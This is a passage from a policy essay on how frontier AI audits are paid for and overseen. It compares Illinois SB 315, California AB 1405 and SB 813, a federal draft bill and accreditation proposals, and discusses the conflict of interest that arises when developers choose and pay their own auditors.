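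The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that running the scheme would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year, though that figure was for an earlier version of the bill. The state can charge auditors an annual fee to cover its reasonable costs. If a hypothetical 50 auditors registered and their fees had to raise $5 million, each would owe $100,000. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but a small testing firm might not be able to. Pressure to keep fees down could leave the state with too little money to investigate anyone.

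Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency must decide by January 2028 how to approve verification organisations and when to suspend them, for instance over a conflict of interest or a misleading report. An earlier version gave this work to a seven-member commission, but the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law instead uses working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers have useful knowledge, but they will help set the rules for organisations that may later assess their employers.

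According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a draft bill that two members of Congress circulated in June 2026 would have a federal centre license auditors. The centre would also set conflict-of-interest rules, review audit results and discipline auditors that broke the rules. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. They would still choose which one, but an auditor that passed every client could lose its licence, which would make leniency much riskier than it is now.

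Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could take away an AI auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. They also propose four assurance levels, which would show readers how far they can rely on an audit. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is the second level, in which auditors get deeper access and rely less on what the company says.

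The levels would make it harder for a developer that bought two days of remote testing to describe it in the same terms as a three-month investigation. They would work only if someone other than the developer and its auditor checked the label, since both would benefit from a higher one. A label also can't show whether the auditor used its access to look hard for problems.

More than 40 people contributed to the proposal, including staff of METR, Apollo and the product-testing company UL Solutions. These organizations could gain work if audits became standard. Not every contributor endorses every recommendation. The contributors' expertise is the main reason to take the technical parts seriously, and some of the recommendations, such as disclosing financial ties and inspecting auditors' work, would put new burdens on their employers.

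The main laws and proposals leave different decisions with the developer:

| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the public gets | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Redacted report within 30 days | No special body |
| California AB 1405 | Audited company | Audited company may pay a reasonable fee | No report required | State register; accountancy board for accountants |
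| California SB 813 | Company, if it wants an assessment | Assessed company may pay market rates | No results required | State agency |
| Federal draft bill | Developer, from licensed organisations | Unclear | Combined findings from many audits | Federal centre |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors | Left to future standards | Accreditation bodies, in the long run |
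| Anthropic's framework | Developer | Government or pooled funding suggested | Evaluator's own review | Possibly a licensing system |

### Whether compulsory audits would enlarge the client-pays market

Compulsory audits would almost certainly increase how much developers pay the people who judge them. If six developers each had to buy an audit every year at $10 million, the low end of Koivula and Tlaie's range, auditors would earn $60 million a year. That is nearly as much as METR's commitments of $71 million over six months, which were unusually large for a nonprofit. The federal draft's twice-yearly schedule could push the total higher. But audits might cost far less than $10 million, since checking a company's procedures could take much less work than testing its models.

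A legal requirement for audits would give honest auditors some protection. A developer that dislikes its evaluator today can go without one, but under SB 315 it would have to hire a replacement, which might find the same problem. Firing the first auditor would therefore be less useful, unless a more lenient firm were available. Gujarat's pollution audits were also compulsory, yet they were unreliable when factories chose and paid the auditors.

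The new auditing work may not go to the existing testing firms. Illinois's SB 315 requires an auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier AI safety. A big accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists or subcontracting to a testing firm. It would depend less on any one developer than Irregular does, because it has thousands of other clients. But it could also sell tax advice and consulting to the developers it audited, and SB 315 does not explicitly limit this the way US rules have limited it for financial auditors since Enron.

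Technology trade groups have argued that the field isn't ready. In a letter opposing AB 1405, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and resources. Although they have an interest in avoiding audits, a sudden legal requirement could well attract firms that can produce a report but know little about AI. But without a requirement, people have less reason to train the auditors that the trade groups say are missing.

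A law can also raise the value of a favourable report, which makes it more tempting to pay for leniency. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless someone suing over harm the model caused showed otherwise. A certificate might then have saved a developer millions in damages, which would have made a certifier that rarely refused one very attractive. Lawmakers dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so a favourable report still has some value in court, but much less.

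OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, which lets them hire their own auditors. They might be more likely to oppose a lottery. But compulsory audits would make it easier to change who pays the auditors, because developers would already have to budget for the expense. If a state required each developer to pay $10 million into a common fund instead of to an auditor of its choice, the developer's costs would rise little, but it could no longer fire an auditor for a harsh report.
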